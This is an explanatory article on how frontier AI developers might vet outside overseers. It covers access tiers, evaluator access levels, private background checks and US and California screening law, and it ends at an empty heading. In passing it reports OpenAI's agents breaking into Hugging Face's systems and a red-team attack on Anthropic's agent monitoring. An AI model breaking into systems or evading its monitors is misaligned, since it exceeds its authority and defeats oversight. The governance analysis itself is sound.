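# Vetting outside overseers of frontier AI companies: background checks, foreign influence and conflicts of interest

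## Who the outside overseers are and why a company would vet them

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They know things about the dangers of those models that the public does not, and they have begun to share some of this information with people they do not employ. An *outside overseer* is someone who reviews, advises on or helps govern an AI company's safety decisions but is not its employee. Vetting means checking that person's record and ties before the company grants access. *Private vetting* is done by a company or its contractor, with the person's consent and under a contract, without a government's powers to investigate.

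Outside overseers are needed because companies can't publish everything without giving dangerous material to anyone who wants it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that many safety-relevant details should stay confidential and require expertise to interpret, so the public must rely on independent experts to review them and report their conclusions. They add that most third-party assessments today rely on public information and publicly available products, which they consider insufficient. Greater access to confidential material makes an overseer's conclusions more valuable, but it also increases the damage the overseer could do by leaking.

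### The kinds of outside overseer

Trustees are the overseers least involved in the company's daily work. The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, and the Trust's design allows that share to grow to a majority. They do not approve individual models, but they need to know how well the company handles its risks, so they need briefings and risk reports more than access to the models.

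An outside director sits on a company's board but doesn't work for the company. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business, has a Safety and Security Committee that reviews the company's safety work and can hold back a release. The committee's members rely largely on evaluation results and management's account of them.

Advisory councils make recommendations to the company, which makes the final decisions. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) names one such council, the Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which helps guide the company's work on mental health. Its members could do most of this work using product plans and examples of how a model answers someone in distress, without needing to see test results about weapons or hacking.

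Embedded evaluators work inside a company for a period, with access to internal systems or staff. Six employees of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, now do this at Anthropic. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated report, they have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The evaluators cannot stop a release, but they decide what to tell the public about risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

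Auditors required by law barely exist yet. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reported in autumn 2026 that no law mandates third-party evaluation and that the European Union's AI Act only recommends it, though Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Such auditors give an opinion on whether a developer has met a standard or kept its own commitments, and leave the remedy to the company or a regulator. It is not yet settled how much they will be allowed to see. Brundage and colleagues propose giving them access to model internals, training processes, compute allocation, governance records and staff interviews, in proportion to the scope of the audit.

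Outside overseers with more authority do not always have more access. A director who can halt a release may read only a summary of the systems, while an evaluator without that power examines them directly. A company that vetted people by seniority could end up vetting the people with the least access most closely.

### What there is to leak

A *sensitive finding* is non-public information about a model or its safeguards that could cause serious harm or help a rival if it leaked. Different findings interest different people.

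In weapons-related testing, OpenAI has asked subject-matter experts to try their own biological scenarios on a "helpful-only" model, a version that answers any request, even a harmful one. The experts scored how far the model would help a novice. A full record of such a session would show which steps the model assists with and where it goes wrong. A terrorist group or a state weapons programme would gain most from the record, because it could learn which model to obtain and what to ask.

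A wider range of people would want details of an unpatched weakness in safeguards. METR lists a project in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and security systems and discovered several new vulnerabilities. Until the developer fixes such vulnerabilities, a list of them is useful to criminal hackers, intelligence services and anyone who wants a model to do what its safeguards forbid. It is much less useful afterwards, so the period of greatest risk may last only weeks or months.

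An unreleased training method keeps its value longer. A rival developer, or a government trying to build up a national champion, could use it to skip the experiments that led to it. A leak could be expensive even if nobody were physically harmed. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR because it fears that evaluators, who may also work for other companies, could leak it. But such technical secrets can also be evidence about risk. A person familiar with the negotiations between labs and evaluators told Reuters, in the report that NDTV carried, that this overlap has led to disputes and redactions.

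Investors are also interested in all three. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public. A trader would pay to learn early that a new model had failed its safety tests.

### Three questions about one person

A company may want to know whether an overseer would leak deliberately. The motive might be money, a grievance, loyalty to another employer or state, or a sincere belief that the public ought to know. Screening for that last motive can weaken oversight, because a check that removes everyone who might speak out will leave overseers who are unwilling to raise concerns publicly.

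Somebody could pressure or trick even an entirely honest overseer into leaking. The overseer may have heavy debts, a secret that exposes them to blackmail, or a parent living within reach of a foreign security service. They may also open a malicious email attachment. Good character is little protection against these risks, and a clean criminal record is almost no evidence about them.

An overseer whose judgment is biased can do harm without leaking any information, because other people may rely on its wrong conclusions. The bias can favour the company or run against it. NPR gives an unusually frank example from METR's own disclosures, though nothing in it suggests that anyone at METR would leak information. METR says it has an incentive to stay on good terms with AI companies because it works with non-public models and uses companies' products without paying for all the computing power. Some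 of the staff and collaborators on the evaluation also had close personal relationships with AI company employees. METR otherwise takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, and it recently adopted a conflict of interest policy.

The same person can do well on some of these questions and badly on others. Suppose a developer wants a retired virologist to review its tests on biological weapons. She spent thirty years in high-containment laboratories without a breach, has no debts, and reported the one stranger who ever approached her about her work. She looks excellent on the first two questions. But she also advises a start-up whose only large customer is the developer, and most of her savings are in the start-up's shares. Her financial interest in the developer's success would lead her to keep its secrets, but it might also lead her to judge its safeguards adequate when they are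 not. Selling the shares and leaving the start-up would remove much of the problem, but selling shares would not help if the concern were instead a brother whom a foreign government could imprison.

### What a security clearance is

A *security clearance* is a government decision that a person is eligible for access to classified information, which a government has marked as secret because its release could damage national security. In the United States, people cannot get one on their own initiative. A government agency must establish that they need it, and officials must investigate them and weigh the results. Most outside overseers do not need a clearance for company information because that information is not classified. A developer that tests its own model with its own staff and money can ordinarily show the results under contract to anyone it chooses, subject to export controls and other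 general law. But an overseer who joins a test built on classified government material needs a clearance for that part of the work, and US law restricts nuclear weapons design information even when a private party produces it.

Companies use the word "clearance" more loosely. NBC Los Angeles' *Anthropic will begin sweeping offices for hidden devices* describes "multiple clearance levels" for Anthropic's employees. These are the company's own levels of access to data and involve no government decision.

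### Why the matter became pressing in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow the improvement of their models. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay included a pledge to give outside evaluators permanent access. One of Amodei's main reasons was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called employee-like access for independent evaluators "a great idea" and, as quoted by Prothom Alo, promised that "we will do the same".

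The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement with four layers:

- controls inside the company on what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
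- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these.

The last two layers both put sensitive findings in front of outsiders, and the committee is easy to overlook because its members are directors, not technical staff. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set up a common government-appointed auditor or prescribe a single testing method. The accord's text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), calls for the auditor to be independent but leaves open how a company should check the people who do the audit. The signatories agreed to meet and set standards, so they could still agree on how to do this.

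Both pledges have since led to appointments. Anthropic took on Accenture as well as METR, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. That month, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing embedded evaluators as one of five principles for legislation.

Short notice makes vetting harder. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its public release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to five business days with OpenAI's Astra model and received four. A background check that began with the notice would take up much of that time, so a company that wants to vet its evaluators properly has to do it before it has a model for them to test.

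### What the companies have published about vetting

Frontier AI companies have published some of the terms on which they admit outside overseers, but none appears to have published a procedure for vetting them.

OpenAI has its third-party assessors sign non-disclosure agreements. Under the contract excerpts it has released, assessors must keep confidential information secret, use it only for the work, and submit publications to OpenAI for approval. One excerpt ends the duty of confidence two years after disclosure for anything that is not a trade secret. That limit suits commercial information, such as a training method, better than a weapons-related result, which may be just as dangerous after two years. OpenAI also says that sensitive access requires strict security measures, but it does not list them or mention background checks.

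Anthropic's fullest statement is *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators should have expertise, be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. Clubic adds that binding agreements cover the METR team, and that METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team is doing. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. METR has published a post outlining how it protects confidential information.

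These terms address the three questions unevenly. A non-disclosure agreement gives a person a reason not to leak deliberately, and the rule on equity removes one source of bias. Neither does much to stop a leak by someone under threat from a foreign government, who may fear that government more than a lawsuit. Keeping certain categories of information closed and walling off the METR team limit how much a compromised evaluator could give away, but they do not help the company find out whether anyone is in a position to compromise an evaluator.

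The companies may well run checks they do not describe. They would have a good reason not to describe them, since a detailed list of what a screener looks for would also help anyone trying to evade screening. But an outsider cannot tell from the published terms how thoroughly the companies checked the METR team, or whether they checked it at all.

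## Matching the depth of vetting to what the overseer will see

Before a company considers any candidate, it should write down which documents, systems and conversations the overseer needs access to, for how long, and whether the overseer can keep copies. For each item, it should then ask how much harm would follow if the item reached the people who would most want it. The item whose leak would do the most harm should determine the depth of vetting, whatever the overseer's title.

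The *PV Basics Fact Sheet*, a short federal guide to personnel vetting, describes a similar approach in US government agencies. An agency chooses the level of vetting by assessing a position's risk and sensitivity, which together show how much damage someone in that position could do.

A company with many overseers will want to sort these judgments into *access tiers*, which are defined levels of information or system access, each with its own vetting requirement. Fixed tiers save effort and give overseers some protection. If the company sets a role's requirements before it knows who will fill it, it can't easily invent an extra check for someone it finds inconvenient.

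### The SL5 sensitivity levels

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme of this kind for AI companies' own positions. SL5, or Security Level 5, means security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable state attackers, equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The standard is a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force. Senior security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to it, but according to the draft, contributors do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

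Under the draft, a company gives every position one of five sensitivity levels, based on the position's access to security-critical infrastructure and to the models the company has decided to protect at SL5. The levels range from Level 1, for ordinary corporate access, to Level 5, for custodians of a model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

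People at every level fill in a "Private SF-86", a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At levels 4 and 5 the company also interviews the person and their references. The obligations that people accept in their access agreements increase more gradually:

- at levels 1 and 2, a standard non-disclosure agreement and an acknowledgement that the company monitors them;
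- at level 3, a duty to report foreign contacts, and limits on other employment;
- at level 4, notice of travel, and acceptance that some actions need a second person's approval;
- at level 5, special rules for weight custodians, and restrictions that continue after they leave.

Monitoring also increases, from periodic criminal record checks and account audits at the lowest level to close observation of system use at the highest. The company rescreens people every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, and also when someone moves to a role at a higher level or monitoring turns up a concern. These intervals differ by only five months, so the levels differ mainly in their interviews, obligations and monitoring.

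Only people at level 5 may enter the most protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including vendors and staff at level 4, needs a level 5 escort throughout. An outside evaluator could presumably work there without passing the level 5 checks, but a level 5 employee would have to stay with them all day.

Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough at the highest level. They call it "inherently limited" and suggest that companies may need government involvement to withstand the attackers the paper describes. This is one reason they require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights. They also leave open how to vet non-US citizens to an equivalent standard, which matters for any developer that uses evaluators from several countries.

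The draft mainly covers staff with access to the weights or the systems around them. It extends the levels to outside developers who build components, but trustees and advisers hardly fit it. Copying it directly would require a trustee who reads a two-page summary to fill in the same long form as an engineer who handles weights, because even level 1, the lowest, requires the Private SF-86.

### What evaluators can reach

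Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe access from the evaluator's side. They propose three levels:

- AL1: the evaluator can send the model prompts and read its answers, but gets minimal information about it. This is *black-box* access.
- AL2: the evaluator gets a partial view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about it. This is *grey-box* access.
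- AL3: the evaluator gets full access to the internals, including the weights, and comprehensive information. This is *white-box* access.

Evaluators with deeper access are less likely to miss a dangerous capability. Charnock and colleagues think leaks are unlikely, but they warn that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

Using these levels directly as vetting tiers would be a mistake at AL1, because someone who sees nothing of a model's internals can still get dangerous material out of it. Charnock and colleagues treat querying a helpful-only model as black-box access, and point out that a malicious evaluator could use such a model for help with a cyberattack. A Just Security article on vetting foreign AI staff notes that a company's internal models can generate export-controlled technical information on demand, so the company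 should record what people ask the model and what it answers, as well as who opened which file.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) break access down further in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with funding from Google and contributions from 39 experts. Its central table rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of risk. The types of access include querying the model, reading its internals, changing them, and seeing training data or test results. The risks include theft of the model, tampering, getting round its safeguards and accidental exposure. A high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means that the access meaningfully helps an attacker, and a low rating means that it contributes only a little or indirectly.

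Permission to change a model's internals ranks as the most dangerous kind of access, with high ratings for tampering, bypassing safeguards and turning the model to harmful use. Read-only access to the internals has a high rating for theft, and querying has a high rating for bypassing safeguards. Test results have a high rating only for accidental exposure, and Hurel and colleagues place them, along with querying, among the least risky kinds of access overall.

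That last judgment suits a spreadsheet of benchmark scores much better than a full record of biological testing. The ratings measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, not how dangerous a particular document is. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, and a company should use them as a starting point and then read the document.

Hurel and colleagues recommend that the evaluator's staff undergo security screening to guard against model theft and third-party vetting to guard against harmful use. They also want the evaluator's organisation to have its security assessed before access begins, to report breaches, and to follow rules for storing transcripts of the model's answers. They make the developer and the evaluator jointly responsible for all of these measures, but do not specify what the screening should contain. Charnock and colleagues list non-disclosure agreements, temporary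 accounts and access to no more information than the work requires. For on-site evaluators, they add personnel screening, escorts and rooms for reading documents, all routine in other industries.

The evaluator's computers deserve as much attention as its people. Hurel and colleagues recall that in February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and that the full model, weights included, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Meta had approved the recipients, but each received a file they could copy.

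### What the EU Code asks for

The European Union has written some screening into its guidance for developers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers it in the chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that following the Code is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models.

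ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists background checks on employees and contractors among the Code's measures against insider threats. It describes them alongside rules that protect model parameters (weights) and let only people who need to be there into data centres and other sensitive workplaces. An evaluator on contract could well count as a contractor. A trustee or an unpaid adviser probably would not, even if they read material that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. A developer could therefore comply fully with this measure and still leave some of its overseers unchecked.

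The Code has separate provisions for outside evaluators, who should be adequately qualified. Qualifications show that someone can run a test properly, but little about whether that person has a compromised laptop or an employer with other interests. Hurel and colleagues report that developers that sign the Code commit to giving evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", which can include access to a model's internal components and to versions without safeguards.

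The Code does not settle how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 matches what the Code calls "best practice", AL2 "the state of the art" and AL3 "more innovative" methods, though they expect these standards may change. If developers come under pressure to offer AL2 or AL3 access, evaluators who passed a light check to query a model will need a closer check.

### Four overseers at one company

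Suppose a developer has four outside overseers who need to see different things. The tiers below are illustrative and do not come from any of the schemes above. Each tier includes the checks in the rows before it.

| Tier and access | What a leak could do | Checks before access | How to lower the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A trustee reads a two-page summary of test results | Embarrass the company or tip off a trader, with little help to an attacker | Proof of identity, a declaration of interests, a non-disclosure agreement | Wait until the results are public |
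| 2. An adviser reads full results of tests on weapons or hacking | Show attackers what the model can do for them and where its safeguards fail | Verified career history and references, a basic background check, questions about outside work and foreign ties | Remove the model's answers and the details of weaknesses |
| 3. An evaluator queries an unreleased model | Give someone dangerous help directly, or reveal ways round the safeguards | An interview, and an assessment of the security of the evaluator's organisation and devices | Keep safeguards on where the test allows, or have company staff enter the evaluator's prompts and remove dangerous answers |
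| 4. An evaluator handles weights or source code | Let a thief copy the model, or a saboteur alter it | The fullest private check, with interviews of references, and government help if state attackers are a serious concern | Run the evaluator's tests on company systems and let only the results leave |

The last column is there because changing what a person sees is often easier than finding out more about them. For example, if the company only wants the retired virologist who reviews tests on biological weapons to tell it whether it asked the right questions, it can give her the questions and scores and redact the model's answers. She could then do the work in tier 1. If she has to judge whether the answers would help a novice, she needs to read them, and the company has to vet her for tier 2.

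In supervised reading, the overseer would see the whole report, but on a company computer in a closed room, without her phone. A hacker who got into her email would find nothing from the report, and she would struggle to pass on all 300 pages. But she could still remember and repeat the two sentences that matter most. Supervised reading is therefore a good reason to relax the checks on her devices, but not the vetting of her personally.

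Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces that let evaluators use some tools for studying a model's internals without direct access to the weights. A tier 4 evaluator who works on site through such an interface could drop to tier 3, because there would be no file of weights to carry away. But some of the privacy tools that would allow deeper study still need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for very large models.

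All of these methods also let the company control what its overseers find out, and redaction is the easiest to abuse. A summary can leave out the one result that would have alarmed the trustee, who would have no way to tell. An overseer in a higher tier could read both the full document and the summary, then tell the trustee whether the summary is fair. METR's right to dispute Anthropic's redactions in public serves a similar purpose.

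### Vetting too much and too little

A cautious company might put everyone through the tier 4 checks. The trustee would then have to disclose her past addresses, her debts and her relatives abroad before she could read two pages. The company would hold intimate information about someone whose job is to judge it, and it might find grounds to reject her that are unrelated to what she would read. Some good candidates would refuse to apply. The checks would also take up investigators' time, which the company needs to vet evaluators who may have only days to test a model.

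Managers are most likely to vet an overseer too lightly when that person is famous. Few want to ask a former cabinet minister or a Nobel laureate about their debts, and people feel they already know such a person. But a reputation built on public work is poor evidence about a recent consulting contract or about whether the person opens attachments from strangers. Fame can also add to the risk, because an attacker who wants a company's secrets can easily find out which well-known people advise it.

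This mistake can also happen gradually. Suppose a well-known director joins the board to read summaries, and the company gives her only the tier 1 checks. Six months later she asks for the full report behind one of them, and a manager sends it to her. She now has tier 2 access, though nobody decided she should. Thiergart and colleagues would have the company review each position's level every year and whenever its duties or access change significantly. For a director, the company can easily follow a stricter rule and compare each document's tier with the tier she has been vetted for before sending it to her.

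Sometimes a company can't finish the appropriate checks in time. Thiergart and colleagues allow provisional access while vetting continues, if the company adds other controls to make up for the missing checks. An evaluator who arrives at short notice could begin by querying the model on a company computer with an employee present, and start work on the weights only after passing the remaining checks.

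## What a private background check can and cannot find

After a company assigns an overseer to a tier, it usually hires a screening firm to do the checks. The firm can search public records, buy commercial data and question people who are willing to talk. It can therefore catch false claims about a person's past fairly well, but it is much worse at discovering that someone secretly works for another party or is afraid of one.

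### The steps of a check

Before a check starts, the company tells the candidate what the screening firm will search and why, and the candidate signs a consent form. A refusal reveals little, because honest people also object to intrusive forms. The form should cover no more than the tier requires, and a release for "any information from any source" is too broad for an adviser who will spend one afternoon reading test results. The U.S. Code's *Permissible purposes of consumer reports* generally bars a screening firm from putting medical information in an employment report unless it is relevant and the person has specifically agreed in writing.

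Identity comes next because every later search depends on it. The firm compares a passport with the candidate's face and collects former names and addresses. This can expose an impostor, but a compromised person with genuine papers will pass. Later searches can miss records if a candidate publishes under one spelling of their name and holds a passport in another, so the firm should ask for both spellings. Asking for proof of identity is reasonable at every tier, though a company has little reason to keep a copy of a trustee's passport.

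Universities and former employers can confirm degrees, job titles and dates. This exposes invented qualifications but can't reveal a job the candidate never listed. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, warns that a technology company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer whose organisation, the 2430 Group, helps companies counter economic espionage. He cites Charles Lieber, a chemist who drew $50,000 a month from a Chinese university while working at an American laboratory. A call to the laboratory would have confirmed Lieber's job there but not revealed the other salary. Verifying every job since school is excessive for most roles. The most important jobs to check are recent ones and any that involved confidential work.

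Private firms in the United States have no complete national register of criminal records to search, so they combine commercial databases with searches at courts where the candidate has lived. These searches find convictions and pending charges, but they miss sealed cases, many foreign ones and anything that nobody prosecuted. The last gap is serious for this role, because a person who passes secrets to a foreign government may have no record until someone catches them. Unlike a student's arrest at a protest decades ago, a recent fraud conviction is relevant to whether a company should trust someone with a list of unpatched weaknesses.

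Governments also publish sanctions lists, which name people and organisations that companies may not do business with. A search takes minutes and is reasonable at every tier. A confirmed match will often rule the candidate out, because paying them could be an offence. But many apparent matches only share a name with someone listed, so the firm has to compare dates of birth before it reports one. A clean search is weak evidence that a candidate isn't working for a foreign intelligence service, which would be unlikely to recruit someone on a public list.

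A credit report can show missed payments and heavy borrowing, which might give someone a motive to sell information or make them easier to pressure. It usually misses foreign loans and money owed to relatives, and it makes people look risky when their debts came from illness or divorce. A credit check is too intrusive for a trustee who only reads summaries, but easier to justify for someone who handles model weights. California lets employers use credit reports only for certain jobs, including some with access to trade secrets. The company must tell the person which exception it is relying on, according to the law firm Seyfarth's guide to the state's employment rules, *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

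Civil lawsuits are often more informative than debts. If a former employer has sued the candidate for taking trade secrets, the company should read the filings and ask for the candidate's side. Disputes that went to private arbitration or settled before anyone filed a case may leave no public record. An old divorce file is public in many places, but a screener seldom has a good reason to open it.

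Public writing includes papers, patents, company filings and social media posts. Acknowledgements and author affiliations can reveal a funder or a second employer that the candidate left off their CV. A search in one language can miss material in another. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer convicted of stealing AI chip designs, pitched them openly to investors in China, according to Lyons, and an English-language search could easily have missed that. Reviewing public writing is also the step that carries the greatest risk to independent oversight, because a screener who reads ten years of posts will learn what the candidate thinks of the company. The company should give the firm a short written list of what to report, such as undeclared affiliations and past leaks of confidential material, and tell it to leave out opinions.

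References and an interview come last, when there are specific gaps to ask about. The best referee has trusted the candidate with confidential information and, preferably, was not chosen by the candidate. In the interview, the company can ask about unexplained trips, outside work and approaches from strangers. An honest person can often quickly explain something that looked alarming on paper, but so may a practised liar, and interviewers tend to overrate their ability to tell the difference. Questions about religion, health or marital happiness are disproportionate at any tier.

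### What US law requires

The main federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), covers much more than credit. It applies to any *consumer report*, which is a report on a person's character, reputation, finances or way of life that a *consumer reporting agency* supplies for decisions such as hiring. A firm that regularly researches job applicants' criminal records for clients is such an agency, according to *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (Federal Trade Commission staff, 2011).

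A company that orders a report for employment purposes has to take four steps:

1. It tells the person in writing that it may obtain a report, in a document that contains nothing else.
2. It gets the person's written authorisation.
3. Before it takes any adverse action based even partly on the report, it gives the person a copy and a summary of their rights.
4. After it acts, it sends a notice of the adverse action.

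An *adverse action* can be milder than a rejection. FTC staff say an employee suffers one if they lose an assignment that needs a security clearance because of a report, even if their pay stays the same. By that reasoning, a company would have to give an evaluator a copy of a report before using it to move them down from tier 3 to tier 2.

A former employer's answers about a candidate count as a consumer report if a screening firm collects them and passes them on. They don't if the company calls the employer itself, because the employer is describing its own dealings with the candidate. If a screening firm goes beyond checking facts, such as by asking whether the employer ever disciplined the candidate, the result is an *investigative consumer report*, which requires further disclosures.

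Federal agencies can sometimes withhold the copy in step 3 during a national security investigation. Private companies have no such exception under the U.S. Code, however sensitive their models are.

Many frontier developers have their headquarters in California, whose *Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act* is stricter than federal law. Under federal law, a report is "investigative" only if someone interviewed people who know the candidate. The California act covers information on a person's character or way of life gathered by any means, so a records search can count. The company must name the screening firm, describe the nature and scope of the inquiry, and offer a box the candidate can tick to get a copy of the report. If the candidate ticks it, the company must send the copy within three business days of receiving the report, whether or not it plans to reject the candidate, according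 to the text on FindLaw.

The act also bars a firm from reporting most adverse information after seven years and bankruptcies after ten. If a neighbour or colleague says something damaging, the firm must try to confirm it with a second source who has direct knowledge before reporting it, unless the first person is the best possible source. A company that does the research itself still has some duties. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.53* requires anyone who gathers public records about a person for employment purposes, without using an agency, to give that person the information.

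### Whether these rules protect people who are not employees

Both laws define "employment purposes" as evaluating someone for employment, promotion, reassignment or retention "as an employee". Most embedded evaluators are employees, so the rules plainly apply if their employer, such as METR or Accenture, orders the check. It is less clear whether the rules apply when an AI company orders a check on a trustee, an outside director, an unpaid adviser or a self-employed evaluator.

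The FTC staff read the federal definition broadly because Congress meant the law to protect people. They say the definition may cover people who are "not technically employees", such as truck drivers who own their vehicles and nonprofit volunteers. An unpaid adviser is much like such a volunteer. An earlier FTC staff letter rejected the argument that a trucking company hiring independent drivers is like a homeowner hiring an electrician.

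Several federal trial courts have disagreed. In the Ohio case, Justia's *Johnson v. Sherwin-Williams Company* (2015), a report showed that a man had convictions for several burglaries. He sued, saying the company had turned him away without first giving him the separate disclosure or a copy of the report. The court held that the law's employment provisions didn't protect independent contractors, as a Wisconsin court had in 2012. An Iowa court followed both, finding the words "as an employee" unambiguous, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Some Clarity* (2018). But rather than dismissing the case outright, it first ordered the parties to exchange evidence on whether the man really was a contractor, so a company can't rely on its contract calling someone a contractor. A Georgia court reached the same conclusion about the law a year later, according to Consumer Financial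 Services Law Monitor's *Another Court Rules Independent Contractor Not an Employee Under FCRA* (2019).

Federal courts in California have been more sympathetic to the FTC staff's view. *Are You Background Checking Your Contractors*, a note from the San Francisco law firm Farella Braun + Martel, describes two 2014 rulings. One held that the duty to give notice before an adverse action was not limited to employers, and the other called the coverage of non-employees an open question. No appeals court had settled the matter when the firm wrote the note. The firm expects California's own act to be interpreted the same way as the federal one, and advises companies to follow the same steps for contractors, volunteers and board members as for employees.

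The wording strongly supports the narrow reading, since "as an employee" is hard to apply to a trustee. But relying on that reading may create another problem. Both laws let a screening firm release a report only for listed purposes, so if vetting a trustee isn't an employment purpose, the company needs another lawful basis. The obvious one is the trustee's written instructions, which Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1786.12* and the federal law both accept. These may not be enough in California, however, because the state's act also lets a company commission a report only for one of several listed purposes, such as employment or insurance. A company can avoid these questions by treating its trustee like a job applicant.

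Firms also follow the steps anyway because the forms cost far less than a lawsuit, particularly when hundreds of people can sue together over the same defective form. A lawyer quoted in *Does the FCRA Apply to Background Checks for Independent Contractors*, from SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, asks how much comfort a company can take from "a handful of district court opinions". He also sees a risk in complying, because a contractor could cite the employment forms as evidence that the company treats them as an employee. That risk is serious for a delivery company with thousands of drivers but small for an AI company with five trustees, so an AI company has little to lose by giving every overseer the full set of protections.

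### The complaint that disclosure defeats counterintelligence

Lyons told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that California's act "in effect" prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. He objects to the copy requirement, arguing that a company shouldn't share a counterintelligence assessment with the person it is about. He asks Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to do these checks.

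He has a point about real agents. Someone working for a foreign service could tick the box, learn within days which of their ties the screener had noticed, and prepare an innocent explanation. The act's exemption for suspected wrongdoing would rarely help, because a company screening a new adviser usually has no particular reason to suspect them.

But "prevents" is too strong, because the act allows a company to ask about foreign ties as long as it tells the person about the inquiry and shares the report on request. The act also protects some of what Lyons wants to keep secret. Unless the person sues, the section on inspecting files, on FindLaw, lets a screening firm withhold sources it used only for its investigation, except public records and commercial databases. A company could also buy a factual report and do the sensitive analysis itself, which would probably keep the analysis outside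 the rules on screening firms' reports. The company would still have to hand over any public records it had gathered.

The case for disclosure is that the person in the report is often the only one who can spot a mistake in it. California's legislature makes this argument about identity theft in the findings that now open its act, since victims may not learn for years that someone else has been using their name. Foreign-influence checks are prone to a similar error. Suppose a screening firm reports that a candidate named Wei Zhang once worked at a Chinese military institute, based on papers by a different Wei Zhang. The candidate would see the error at once and could dispute it under the act, and the firm would have 30 days to reinvestigate without charge. If nobody shows her the report, the company drops her and she never learns why.

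Thirty days is too long for an evaluator with two weeks' notice of a test, which is another reason to run the checks early. Just Security suggests a narrower change than Lyons does, in which Congress would override only the state's procedural rules, and only for defined sensitive AI roles. Alternatively, the government could do the counterintelligence work, keep the details and give the company a recommendation on access. That would protect the government's methods, but it would make it even harder for Wei Zhang to see or challenge the mistake in her file. Any such arrangement would need someone outside the company who could see the evidence and hear her response to it.

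### What no private check can reach

Private companies can't search the FBI's criminal-history records unless a statute authorises it. Some industries, including banking and nuclear power, are covered by such statutes. A developer that isn't covered has to rely on court searches and commercial databases.

Intelligence files are even harder for a private firm to get. A government may know that a foundation is a front for a foreign intelligence service, or that an officer of that service has been cultivating a particular scientist. A screening firm would see only a research grant and a conference invitation. Spending more money or getting the candidate's consent would not reveal the connection, because the candidate may not know about it either.

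Companies can't fill these gaps with lie detectors. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring, or even requesting, that employees and job applicants take a lie-detector test. Its exceptions include investigations of a specific theft or similar loss and government testing of some contractors' staff, but none covers routine screening by an AI company. Trustees and unpaid advisers may fall outside this law, as they may fall outside the FCRA, because it too protects employees and applicants. An embedded evaluator is an employee of METR or Accenture, which can't require the test. A developer that demanded one as a condition of access would at least risk a lawsuit.

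The rules on criminal records are tighter in Europe. In the United Kingdom, most roles qualify only for a basic check, which shows "unspent" convictions, those the law doesn't yet treat as past. The law reserves fuller checks for listed kinds of work, such as work with children. In the European Union, a company may handle data about convictions only under official control or where EU or national law allows it, so the rules vary by country. A developer with evaluators in London, Paris and San Francisco can't run the same criminal check on all of them.

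### What a flag is worth

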